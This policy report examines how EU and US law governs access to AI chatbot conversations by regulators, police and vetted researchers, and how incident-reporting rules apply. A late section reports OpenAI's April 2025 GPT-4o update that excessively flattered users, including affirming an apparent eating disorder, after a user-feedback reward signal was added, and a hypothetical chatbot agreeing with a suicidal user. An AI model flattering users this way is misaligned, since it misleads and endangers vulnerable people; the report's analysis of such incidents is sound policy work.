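Supporters of government access can argue that the order weakens the privacy objection, since a regulator bound by strict limits would be less intrusive than a litigant. Opponents can reply that the order shows what happens to sensitive records once they are stored. The opponents have the better argument about collecting text in bulk. The blind audit described earlier needs a little over 5,000 conversations, compared with the 20 million the court ordered, and those conversations never leave the company. Removing names from the larger set is weak protection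 by comparison.

Technology may settle part of the dispute by making chats unreadable to providers. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes users' chats with its AI inside hardware the company cannot see into. Christakis notes that a provider cannot easily hand over a conversation it cannot read, but also cannot step in to prevent harm. If such modes spread, an authority would have to rely on its own test accounts, chats donated by users, and totals that the hardware was built to release. Broad government demands for chat text could encourage more companies to adopt these modes.

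### Police access and self-censorship

A regulator that collects chats to study elections could become a source of evidence for the police. Before the designation, Szczepanski (2026) raised an early version of this worry in *ChatGPT under the DSA*, arguing that a law designed for the public circulation of other people's content could become a tool for supervising private conversations. The counterargument is that much of the harm from chatbots happens in private, so a regulator that looked only at public content would miss it. Regulators can also examine how an assistant behaves without identifying its users. But this counterargument holds only if the law and the technology keep supervision of assistants separate from supervision of their users.

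Police can already obtain chats with subpoenas, court orders and warrants. They can also ask a company to preserve records, which can stop a user from deleting a chat. Companies sometimes report alarming conversations to police themselves, and Christakis examines three episodes from 2025 and 2026, including a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg. He found that companies disclose almost nothing to the public about their criteria for reporting, the number of reports they make or their error rates.

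Christakis sees a new danger in the "reverse-prompt warrant", a warrant to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt rather than to obtain a known suspect's records. Police could use one to find a person who asked how to make a bomb, but a hostile government could use one to find everyone who asked how to join a banned protest.

The tools that produce statistics could make such searches easier. To count conversations about suicide, a classifier has to identify them, and a company that stores the labels with account numbers has a list of the people involved. Anthropic can already use Clio to link results to accounts when it investigates misuse. An authority that asks only for counts should therefore also ask whether the company keeps the labels, and for how long.

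People may also censor themselves if they think officials are reading their conversations. Some users with suicidal thoughts might stop confiding in ChatGPT, and while a few might turn to a doctor or a friend instead, others might tell nobody. This effect would be hard to measure, because questions that people decide not to ask leave no record. It could even make a provider look safer, because the rate of worrying conversations would fall.

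Christakis argues that users often treat chats as private although the law does not, so some of their openness comes from a mistaken belief. Telling people accurately how their chats can already be accessed might make them more cautious, even if regulators never read any chats. This weakens the case that regulators would cause that caution, but it also means that each new power could add to a justified fear.

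### Pressure to change the answers

Data on how an AI assistant influences its users can help a government influence what the assistant says. A minister who learns that a chatbot criticises the government's housing policy in 30 percent of relevant replies can complain to the company and ask a month later whether the figure has fallen. The company may reduce the criticism without a formal order, especially if the same government is buying its software or deciding whether to fine it.

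Governments can pressure AI companies without good data. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after complaining that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on consumer-protection law, as do the states suing OpenAI. The same kind of law can therefore support an investigation into users' delusions or an attempt to get friendlier answers from chatbots.

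Better evidence can sometimes protect a company from such pressure. If an independent auditor has found that an assistant treats parties evenly across thousands of replies, a single embarrassing screenshot is less persuasive. This protection is strongest when the auditor publishes both the result and the scoring rules, so an official cannot quote only the convenient part.

The DSA gives the Commission a lot of discretion. The risks it covers include "negative effects on civic discourse", and the officials who obtain the data can also order a company to remedy a breach. The Act limits the Commission more in emergencies. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission can order companies to act for up to three months, and can extend that period. It must publish the decision, and the company chooses the specific measures. Some of these limits do not apply to ordinary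 enforcement over an election, although a company can challenge a decision in the EU courts.

In the United States, the First Amendment right to free speech also limits disclosure laws. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024, a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive, and ruled that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law.

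A US law based on the reporting template described earlier could face the same challenge. If it required a company to publish the share of its replies that were "politically biased", the company could argue that the government was forcing it to adopt a contested label. The company would have a weaker argument against filing the text of its system prompt, the dates of changes or the number of election conversations, because US courts generally apply a more lenient test when a law requires businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. Companies would still dispute what counts as uncontroversial.

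A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring a company to file only facts, namely its prompts and change log, and leaving researchers or an auditor to score its AI's replies for bias under their own names. An agency's investigation of a suspected deception would also be easier to defend legally than a law that makes every company report on its views, because the agency would be seeking evidence about a particular claim.

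### What the safeguards can prevent

The most common safeguard is to restrict data to a fixed purpose, and the DSA already does this. Regulators may use data obtained under Article 40 only to check compliance with the Act, and Article 79 applies a similar limit to information from requests, interviews and inspections. Article 79 does not mention the access to databases that the Commission can order under Article 72, an odd omission, since that power comes closest to users' records. The purpose is also broad, because compliance covers elections, public health, public security and fundamental rights. A safer request would state a narrower question, such as whether a 14 October update changed answers about candidates, and bar the authority from using the data for any other.

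A purpose limit implies a ban on passing chats to the police, but the data provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act do not contain an explicit ban. American law is looser, since the Federal Trade Commission may share confidential company information with law enforcement agencies that promise to protect it. A ban would be more convincing if courts refused to admit any evidence that reached the police through a regulator, because prosecutors would then have little reason to ask regulators for chats. It would need an exception for immediate threats to life, and the authority should publish how often it uses the exception to help keep it narrow. The most reliable protection is for the authority's staff to work inside the company and take out only counts, so that they have no conversations to pass on.

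Deletion dates conflict with the Commission's need to keep its evidence and the company's right to see the case against it. The Commission normally has five years to impose a penalty, but investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A rule that requires deletion when the case ends could therefore let officials keep someone's conversation about a divorce for more than a decade, and the DSA's enforcement articles set no earlier date. One solution is for the company to keep the text under a preservation order while the authority keeps only a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation. If the case reaches court, the fingerprint can show whether the company has altered the text. The company should store the preserved text separately from its live systems and delete it on a fixed date unless a judge extends the deadline.

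Access logs record which official opened which conversation, when and why. They can deter an employee from looking up a neighbour or an ex-partner, but only if someone outside the investigating team reads them. They cannot reveal misuse ordered by the officials' superiors, because every entry would look authorised. The logs should also record officials' searches, since a search for "users who criticise the minister" would be more alarming than the opening of any single conversation.

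An independent body could prevent that kind of misuse if it approved sensitive demands in advance. The Commission is a political institution, and it investigates, decides and imposes fines under the DSA. A company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a formal information demand, but only after the Commission has made it. Users usually will not know about the demand, even though it may cover what they wrote. A national judge may have to authorise the use of force during an inspection, but can check only that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge cannot question whether the inspection is necessary.

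Officials should need prior approval only to read conversations or to run a query that could identify a small group. Requiring it for every request would be too slow, and a demand for system prompts hardly needs it. The approving body should include people who can understand the query, because a judge without technical help may not notice that a harmless-looking filter picks out one religious community. Urgent requests could go ahead before approval, as long as the body reviews them within a few days and can order the data deleted if it refuses.

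The DSA is weakest on publication. The Commission must publish the main content of its decisions on breaches, fines, penalties, interim measures and binding commitments, but it has no such duty for information requests or demands for data. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which examines the Commission's case against X, describes enforcement as substantially opaque because so few legal documents are public. Outsiders who cannot see regulators' requests cannot tell whether regulators question one company far more often than its rivals, or only in the weeks before an election.

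An authority could publish each demand with the company's name, the legal basis, the kind of data and the number of conversations involved. It could delay publication when an early announcement would help a company hide evidence, but the delay should have a fixed limit, perhaps six months. The list should include demands the authority later withdrew, because a withdrawn demand can still frighten a company into changing its assistant's answers. Providers could publish the same list, so that journalists could ask about any demand that appeared on only one.

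## Access for vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Outside researchers can also use the DSA to get data from a company. They cannot fine anyone, and they must publish what they find. EU lawmakers made this access a legal right because data that companies share voluntarily can be faulty, and companies can stop sharing it at any time.

### Access on the companies' terms

In 2020 Facebook gave academics a very large dataset on the links people shared on its platform, with noisy counts of how many users had seen and clicked each one. In September 2021 it admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. Nobody could have found the error from the dataset alone, but Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published on its most viewed content.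 People with no detectable politics probably read different news from committed partisans, so the omission cast doubt on any study that had used the data to describe American news habits.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked more closely with academics on the 2020 US presidential election. Meta's staff ran the experiments, and the academics had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed outside observer, called this arrangement "independence by permission". In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. Their political attitudes hardly changed, according to the paper *Science* published in 2023. A year later, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in the same journal that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, partly to limit misinformation. The comparison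 group had therefore been using an unusually cautious version. The research team stood by their results, but nobody can now say what the ordinary algorithm would have done. A dated log of changes would have revealed the problem before publication.

Companies also closed tools that researchers could use without a partnership. X ended free access to its research API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used to track how public posts spread. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the data researchers can get. Anthropic could end its programme for studying Claude conversations just as easily.

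### The route for public data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. One, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on a very large service, such as public posts. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, researchers apply for this data directly to the company, and the regulator cannot apply on their behalf. The company therefore decides whether to grant requests for data that may embarrass it.

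The outcome of an application depends heavily on the company. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who found that application processes differ widely and that companies still dispute which data is public. In another report, Bruns noted that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Of the 27 researchers in Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) who had used a company's existing access programme, two received all the data they had asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none.

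In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* lists three breaches: the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, an opaque archive of advertisements and the failure to give researchers access to public data. The Commission objected, among other things, to terms of service that stopped researchers from collecting public posts with their own software. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the full decision became public when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released it, calling it a "secret censorship ruling", although the DSA requires publication.

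The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the public-data route, but that route offers little to anyone studying chatbots, because the conversations are private. OpenAI's terms forbid automated extraction of its output, much as X's terms forbade collecting posts. If the answers ChatGPT gives to anyone who asks count as publicly accessible, projects that ask it the same questions every week might have a right to do so through the app, though this is untested. OpenAI could reply that an answer is not publicly accessible because it does not exist until someone asks for it.

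### From application to data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator. If the application is approved, the Coordinator demands the data from the company on the researcher's behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect at the end of October 2025, sets out the details.

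The process is supposed to start with a catalogue that each company must publish, describing the data it holds and suggesting how researchers could safely use it. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data that it leaves out. What the catalogue covers matters because applicants have to name specific data without knowing what the company records. *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, identifies this difficulty from pilot studies. Weller called the existing catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial.

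Researchers apply through an online portal. They must prove that they belong to a research organisation, have no relevant commercial interest and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding, explain why they need the data for the period they have chosen, and promise to publish the results free of charge. They may study only systemic risks in the EU and the measures companies take against them. Researchers based in the EU can apply through their own country's Coordinator, which gives a first opinion, but the Coordinator in the company's home country decides. For OpenAI that is the Irish regulator, which accepts documents only in English or Irish.

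The Coordinator has 80 working days to send the company a reasoned request or to tell the researchers why it will not. In justified cases it can set a later date, and the regulation puts no limit on the extension. The request states when access begins and ends and what conditions apply. The Coordinator publishes an overview of the request on the portal, which the Commission does not have to do for its own demands.

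Article 40(5) of the DSA then gives the company 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose another way of giving access, and the Coordinator has 15 days to rule. The regulation's preamble adds that commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but should not lead automatically to a refusal.

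A company that disagrees with the Coordinator's ruling has five working days to ask for mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to agree on a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more working days. The company pays for it, the Coordinator can decline to take part, and the ruling stands if the talks fail.

| Stage | Time limit | Days since application |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days | 112 |
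| Company asks for changes | 15 days | 127 |
| Coordinator rules on the changes | 15 days | 142 |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days | 149 |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 177 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 233 |

With public holidays, the total is about eight months. This excludes the months of preparation, any extension of the first deadline and the time the company then has to deliver the data. Either side can also go to court before, during or after the mediation.

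For sensitive data, the Coordinator can require a secure environment, a closed computer system where researchers analyse data without taking it away. The company or a third party may run it. Each researcher has a personal login and can open only the data the request covers, and the system logs every access. The environment must have enough computing power for the project, and the company may not forbid standard analysis software unless the reasoned request says so. The company must also supply the codebooks and change records researchers need to understand the data, a right that the academics who worked with Facebook's link dataset did not have.

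### The first year of applications

In the Irish survey, conducted before the route opened, 103 researchers planned to submit 602 applications within a year, 448 of them in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the opening, Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The survey had spread through researchers' own networks, so it probably attracted enthusiasts. Only 16 percent of respondents had full funding for the work they planned. Most of the 49 applications concerned social media, though some covered companies' AI features.

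*If at first you don’t succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes their team's rejected application for TikTok data. The team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The data they requested included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch Coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026.

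The application failed on five of seven points. It did not prove that the researchers qualified, although all of them worked at Dutch universities, because some documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. It also gave too little detail on their commercial independence, security measures, need for the data and plans for publication. Two of them had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. The researchers had prepared the application like a grant proposal, and concluded that it was really a legal filing that a company could challenge in court. They advise involving the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also fault themselves for applying before the regulators had published guidance, which took up time that an overloaded authority could have spent on others.

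The Irish regulator is strict because a company could easily win a first case against a weak approval, and that might hurt every later applicant. But according to Bruns's summary of Weller's talk, no Coordinator in the EU had approved an Article 40(4) application by 16 September 2026. The first approval should be easy to spot because an overview of the request must appear on the portal.

This contradicts one published claim that the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has already obtained access. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request, which the group sent to the German Coordinator in the first week of the new rules. The group asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary. In its press release announcing the project, AlgorithmWatch likewise wrote that it was "requesting data".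 The group had already asked for data on chatbots in February 2024, ahead of that June's European Parliament elections, but then waited 20 months for the Commission's detailed rules to take effect.

### A request to OpenAI on the election question

Suppose the shift in ChatGPT's answers in the earlier French election example happens on 10 March 2027, and a team at a French university applies for data on 1 April. OpenAI's additional duties will have begun in January, so the team can use Article 40(4). The Irish regulator's decision would be due in late July. If OpenAI used every stage of the procedure, the team would start work in late November, months after the election, so the project could only explain what had happened.

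Each new application would start another wait of 80 working days, which makes it hard to begin with the least intrusive source and ask for more later. The team should instead request all the data at once and propose that the Coordinator release it in two steps. The regulation lets the Coordinator attach legal, technical and organisational conditions to access, and this power seems broad enough to allow a two-step release.

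| Data | Period and form | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Every change to prompts, models, filters, memory and search for users in France, 1 February to 30 April, with the text of each prompt | What changed on 10 March? |
| Staged releases | Existing comparisons of users with and without each update | Was the cause the update or the news? |
| Daily counts | Conversations under each version, with and without web search | How many people could it have reached? |
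| Conversation text | Random samples from the 14 days before and after the shift, in a secure environment | Did the slant depend on memory or long exchanges? |

The text would come in the second step, and only if the rest left the cause unclear. The public summary could read:

> The researchers request data from OpenAI to study whether a change to ChatGPT in March 2027 altered its answers about candidates in the French presidential election. They ask for a dated list of changes to the service in France from 1 February to 30 April 2027, the results of staged releases, and daily counts of conversations under each version. If these data do not identify the cause, they ask for a random sample of conversations from the 14 days before and after the change, which they will read in a secure environment.

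The team has to justify the size of its sample. If readers judged that 10 percent of election conversations before the change contained a one-sided reply, the team could reliably detect a rise of about 2.2 percentage points with samples of 3,000 conversations from each fortnight. At three minutes a conversation, each of two readers would need 300 hours. Finding those 6,000 conversations would be more intrusive than reading them, because software would have to sort through about 1.2 million conversations if elections came up as rarely as they did with Claude in September 2026. Elections would probably come up more often during a presidential campaign. The team should promise that nobody will open a conversation the software has not selected, apart from a few hundred needed to check the software for mistakes.

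Because the chats contain political opinions, the application must name a legal ground for using them, such as scientific research. It should also include a formal assessment of the risks to users. The Center for User Rights, a project of a German civil rights organisation, offers a web tool that generates documents for the security part of an application.

The team also has to choose who runs the secure environment. If OpenAI runs it, the chats stay where they already are, but the company can see which ones the researchers open. A third party would avoid that but create a second copy that could leak. For chats this personal, the company's own system is the better choice, provided the Coordinator can also see the access logs. Researchers should export only counts and rates, after a check for groups small enough to identify someone.

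The team could promise to publish its scoring rules, the rates it finds and how often its readers disagreed. It would publish no chats. It could accept a confidentiality agreement that protects the wording of OpenAI's prompts, as long as it may still report that an edit changed the answers. The regulation gives OpenAI no right to approve the findings, whereas Anthropic made the final decision on what its outside researchers received.

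OpenAI has several plausible objections. It could argue that the data no longer exists, which is one of the two grounds for objection that the DSA allows. It normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, so many of the March conversations would be gone by late November. The chats that users deleted are probably the most revealing. The regulation doesn't require companies to preserve data while an application is pending. The team could ask the Commission for a retention order, but that may not cover chats.

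OpenAI could also object that it has no count of election conversations and need not create one. This argument is weaker, because the team can count the stored chats itself inside the secure environment. If OpenAI claims that its prompts are trade secrets, the Coordinator has to weigh how likely and serious the harm from disclosure would be and whether the secure environment already prevents it. Researchers who can read a prompt there but not copy it pose little threat to OpenAI's business.

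OpenAI might then dispute whether its duties cover chats that never involved a web search. If the team requested chats with and without searches separately, it would keep half of its evidence even if it lost that argument. OpenAI could also argue that anyone can test ChatGPT from outside. The regulation does require researchers to justify requesting data they could get elsewhere, but outsiders cannot count other people's conversations or test a version that the company withdrew in April.

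### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies exploit this gap by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. This reading would suit statisticians but exclude much of what historians and ethnographers would want, including the text of conversations.

The regulation supports a wider reading. Its preamble gives examples of data researchers can request, including individual users' histories of what they saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and records of changes to content moderation systems. It presents these as current examples that may change over time. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's decision on X also interprets broadly which data may be relevant to systemic risks. But the examples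 come from social media, and a chatbot provider could point out that they include neither conversations nor system prompts. Even so, a chat is arguably a chatbot's closest equivalent to a history of what a user saw, and a system prompt that forbids topics partly functions as a moderation system.

A model is harder to fit into the definition. To find out whether a new prompt caused the slant, the team would want to run the old and new prompts on the model that was live in March. Model weights are data in the ordinary sense, but a Coordinator is unlikely to order a company to hand them over. The team could send OpenAI 1,000 questions to run with both prompts and ask for the answers, which would be a request to produce new data. The AI Act gives the AI Office a clearer power to test a model, so researchers may do better to publish their questions and suggest that the Office use them.

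### Researchers as a substitute for regulators

Giving data to vetted researchers has advantages over giving it to a government authority. Researchers cannot punish a company for its chatbot's answers, so they are poorly placed to pressure it into answers that suit them. They must publish their findings, so other teams can dispute them. Under the regulation, their results are also expected to help the Commission enforce the DSA.

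Still, a government that relied only on these researchers would get answers to the questions they found interesting and could fund. In the Irish survey, 42 percent chose elections, civic discourse and public security as the main risk they wanted to study, and 3 percent chose serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. The survey took place in spring 2025, before ChatGPT's designation, and interest in chatbots may have grown since. But if those proportions held, few researchers would study delusions and dependence, even though these are the harms on which company records hold the most evidence that outsiders lack.

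Researchers also face risks that officials do not. In the same survey, 43 percent worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms, and 58 percent named a lack of secure funding as a barrier. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that universities reward journal publications, and that findings may be hard to publish if the data is too sensitive for reviewers to see. They ask whether the procedure suits forensic investigations, since these would resemble contract research.

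The Commission has to investigate urgent questions itself. It can demand a change log without waiting 80 working days and can punish a company that withholds it. Researchers are more useful for studying slow problems, such as whether people who confide in a chatbot for a year become more isolated, and for checking a regulator's conclusions afterwards. The Commission could also order OpenAI to preserve its records so that a university team could apply for them later.

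### British plans

Britain is still working out its own rules for researcher access. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations requiring services covered by the Online Safety Act to give information to independent researchers. Boutopoulou, who led a report for a publicly funded taskforce on the subject, was still arguing for better access in September 2026. She argues that without data, nobody outside the companies can tell whether new safety measures for teenagers work, such as the default time limits that Meta has agreed to introduce in the United States and that the British government expects for users in Britain.

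Ofcom, the British regulator, has considered an independent intermediary between companies and researchers. The intermediary could prepare standard datasets and run one shared secure environment, so universities would not each have to prove their own security. That would have removed at least one of the five grounds on which Goanta and Iamnitchi's application failed. But a shared environment would also put a great deal of sensitive data in one place, so for chat text, having the intermediary supervise access inside the company would be safer.

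Companies are likely to resist. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the three companies challenged demands for data that Ofcom had made for its own use, and that X described them as "the most burdensome" request it had received from any regulator. Researchers cannot fine companies, so they would need rules that set deadlines for the companies and let Ofcom enforce them. Unless Parliament also widens the Online Safety Act to cover chatbots without search or content sharing, researchers could get data on a teenager's Instagram feed but not on the companion chatbot the same teenager uses.

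## Reporting incidents of harmful influence

Regulators and researchers can request data only if they already have some reason to want it. Incident reporting instead requires the company to come forward when something goes wrong. An incident report is a short account of one harmful event or near miss, covering what happened, when, which system was involved, who was harmed and what the company did about it.

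### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Aviation and medicine have used such reports for decades, and four features make them work.

With clear criteria, people know when to report. American drug companies, for example, have 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a reaction that is serious, such as a death or a hospital stay, and missing from the drug's label. They must report even if they doubt that the drug caused the reaction, because establishing the cause can take years.

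Protection from punishment encourages people to admit mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and has no power to punish pilots. If a pilot reports a mistake to NASA within ten days, and the mistake was neither deliberate nor criminal, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. NASA removes names before sharing a report.

Shared formats let officials combine reports from many sources. A valid drug report, for example, needs only a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction.

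Finally, somebody has to act on the reports. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, which suggests that reports help little where nobody has the money or authority to respond.

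Even established reporting systems miss most cases. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of adverse drug reactions and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent. The number of reports therefore reflects people's willingness to report as well as the amount of harm.

Stein and colleagues recommend deciding whether a reporting scheme is mainly for learning or for accountability. The two goals conflict, because a company that expects a fine will disclose as little as it can. In 2024, Dixon and Frase of CSET proposed a compromise that combines compulsory reports of serious harm, voluntary reports of lesser events and a channel for reports from the public. The public channel is especially useful for reporting harmful influence, because relatives may notice a change in a user before the company does.

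The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that this will necessarily hold in practice.

Governments can make incident reports comparable by using the reporting framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2025. The framework has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, but it does not oblige anyone to file a report. The OECD defines an AI incident broadly enough to include a series of events and harm to communities, and uses the separate term "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. In draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align the AI Act's reporting with the OECD framework wherever possible.

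### Six reporting rules

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophe; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control; some deception by a model | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
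| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or other serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority or AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for systems the AI Office supervises | In practice, December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm linked to one of the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Same, for breach of the underlying legal duty | Enforceable since August 2026 |
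| California, SB 243 | None; yearly count of crisis referrals | Yearly, from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |

The California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly the same reporting trigger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's. All three laws require companies to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

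The state laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report incidents. California gives a company 15 days after it discovers an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives it 72 hours from when it has reason to believe an incident has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same 72-hour deadline.

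All three cover only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few models exceed. A small company whose companion app runs on another developer's model has no duty to report, even if its users are among the most attached to their chatbots.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports only from providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. According to Orrick, the duties for most of these systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless its provider later modifies it substantially. The 2026 amending law also redirects some reports from national authorities to the AI Office, including those on high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose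 model.

The dates for the rules on general-purpose models have not changed. Providers of the most advanced models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Code's reporting deadlines include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health (ALLAI, 2025). Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The state laws require no comparable follow-up. California lets a company amend its report but doesn't require it to.

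SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report annually how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number could rise because more users are in distress or because the operator has become better at noticing distress, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the service is bad.

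### The update that flattered its users

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI gave them a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind the app. The new version praised users excessively and confirmed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations that celebrated hunger.

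OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI adjusts its models towards replies that score well on several "reward signals", which measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. One of the changes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the flattery worse.

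Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone. Its automatic tests gave good results because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had separate research on emotional reliance. Users in a small trial also liked the new version. The company gave these favourable results more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

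By Sunday 27 April OpenAI recognized the problem, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle updates, test for sycophancy and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. Willison (2025), who had found the company's first statement lacking in detail, compared the fuller one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

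Even if all six rules had been in force, none would clearly have required that account. The state laws would not have applied because the update caused no catastrophe and OpenAI had not lost control of the model. Article 73 would not have applied because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system. The Code comes closest, since it would have given OpenAI 15 days to report if the company had reason to suspect that the flattery had seriously harmed someone's health. But OpenAI recognised the fault from the model's replies and users' reactions, before anyone had established an injury.

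A report would not have ended the episode sooner either. Under New York's 72-hour limit, OpenAI could have waited to file one until Wednesday 30 April, a day after it finished restoring the old version. A report would have been useful mainly for details the public still lacks. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often the model flattered users before and after the update, or how many people received flattering replies.

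Reporting rules should also avoid delaying repairs. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before it investigates an incident by altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause. A company in OpenAI's position should be free to withdraw a bad update at once, as long as it keeps a working copy and a record of each change.

### One death and a gradual slant

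Suppose a 19-year-old confides in a chatbot every night for five months and then takes his own life. His parents find that the chatbot had agreed with him that he should not burden them with his troubles. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long chats with its chatbot.

The state laws would probably not require a report. A single death can be enough, but only if it follows unauthorised access to the model's weights or loss of control of the model. Otherwise, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so even 51 separate suicides would not qualify. The model would also have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit one of a few listed crimes without meaningful human oversight. Encouraging suicide is a crime in many places, but the laws don't list it.

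If the young man lived in France, the Code would give the provider ten days to report once it knew or reasonably suspected that its model had contributed to his death. A company that has not signed the Code would still have to report without undue delay under the AI Act. But a provider might never learn of the death, because his log would end just as it would if he had moved to a rival service. The Code therefore expects companies to check press reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report harm. In California, SB 243 would at most require the provider to include any crisis referrals he had received in its yearly total.

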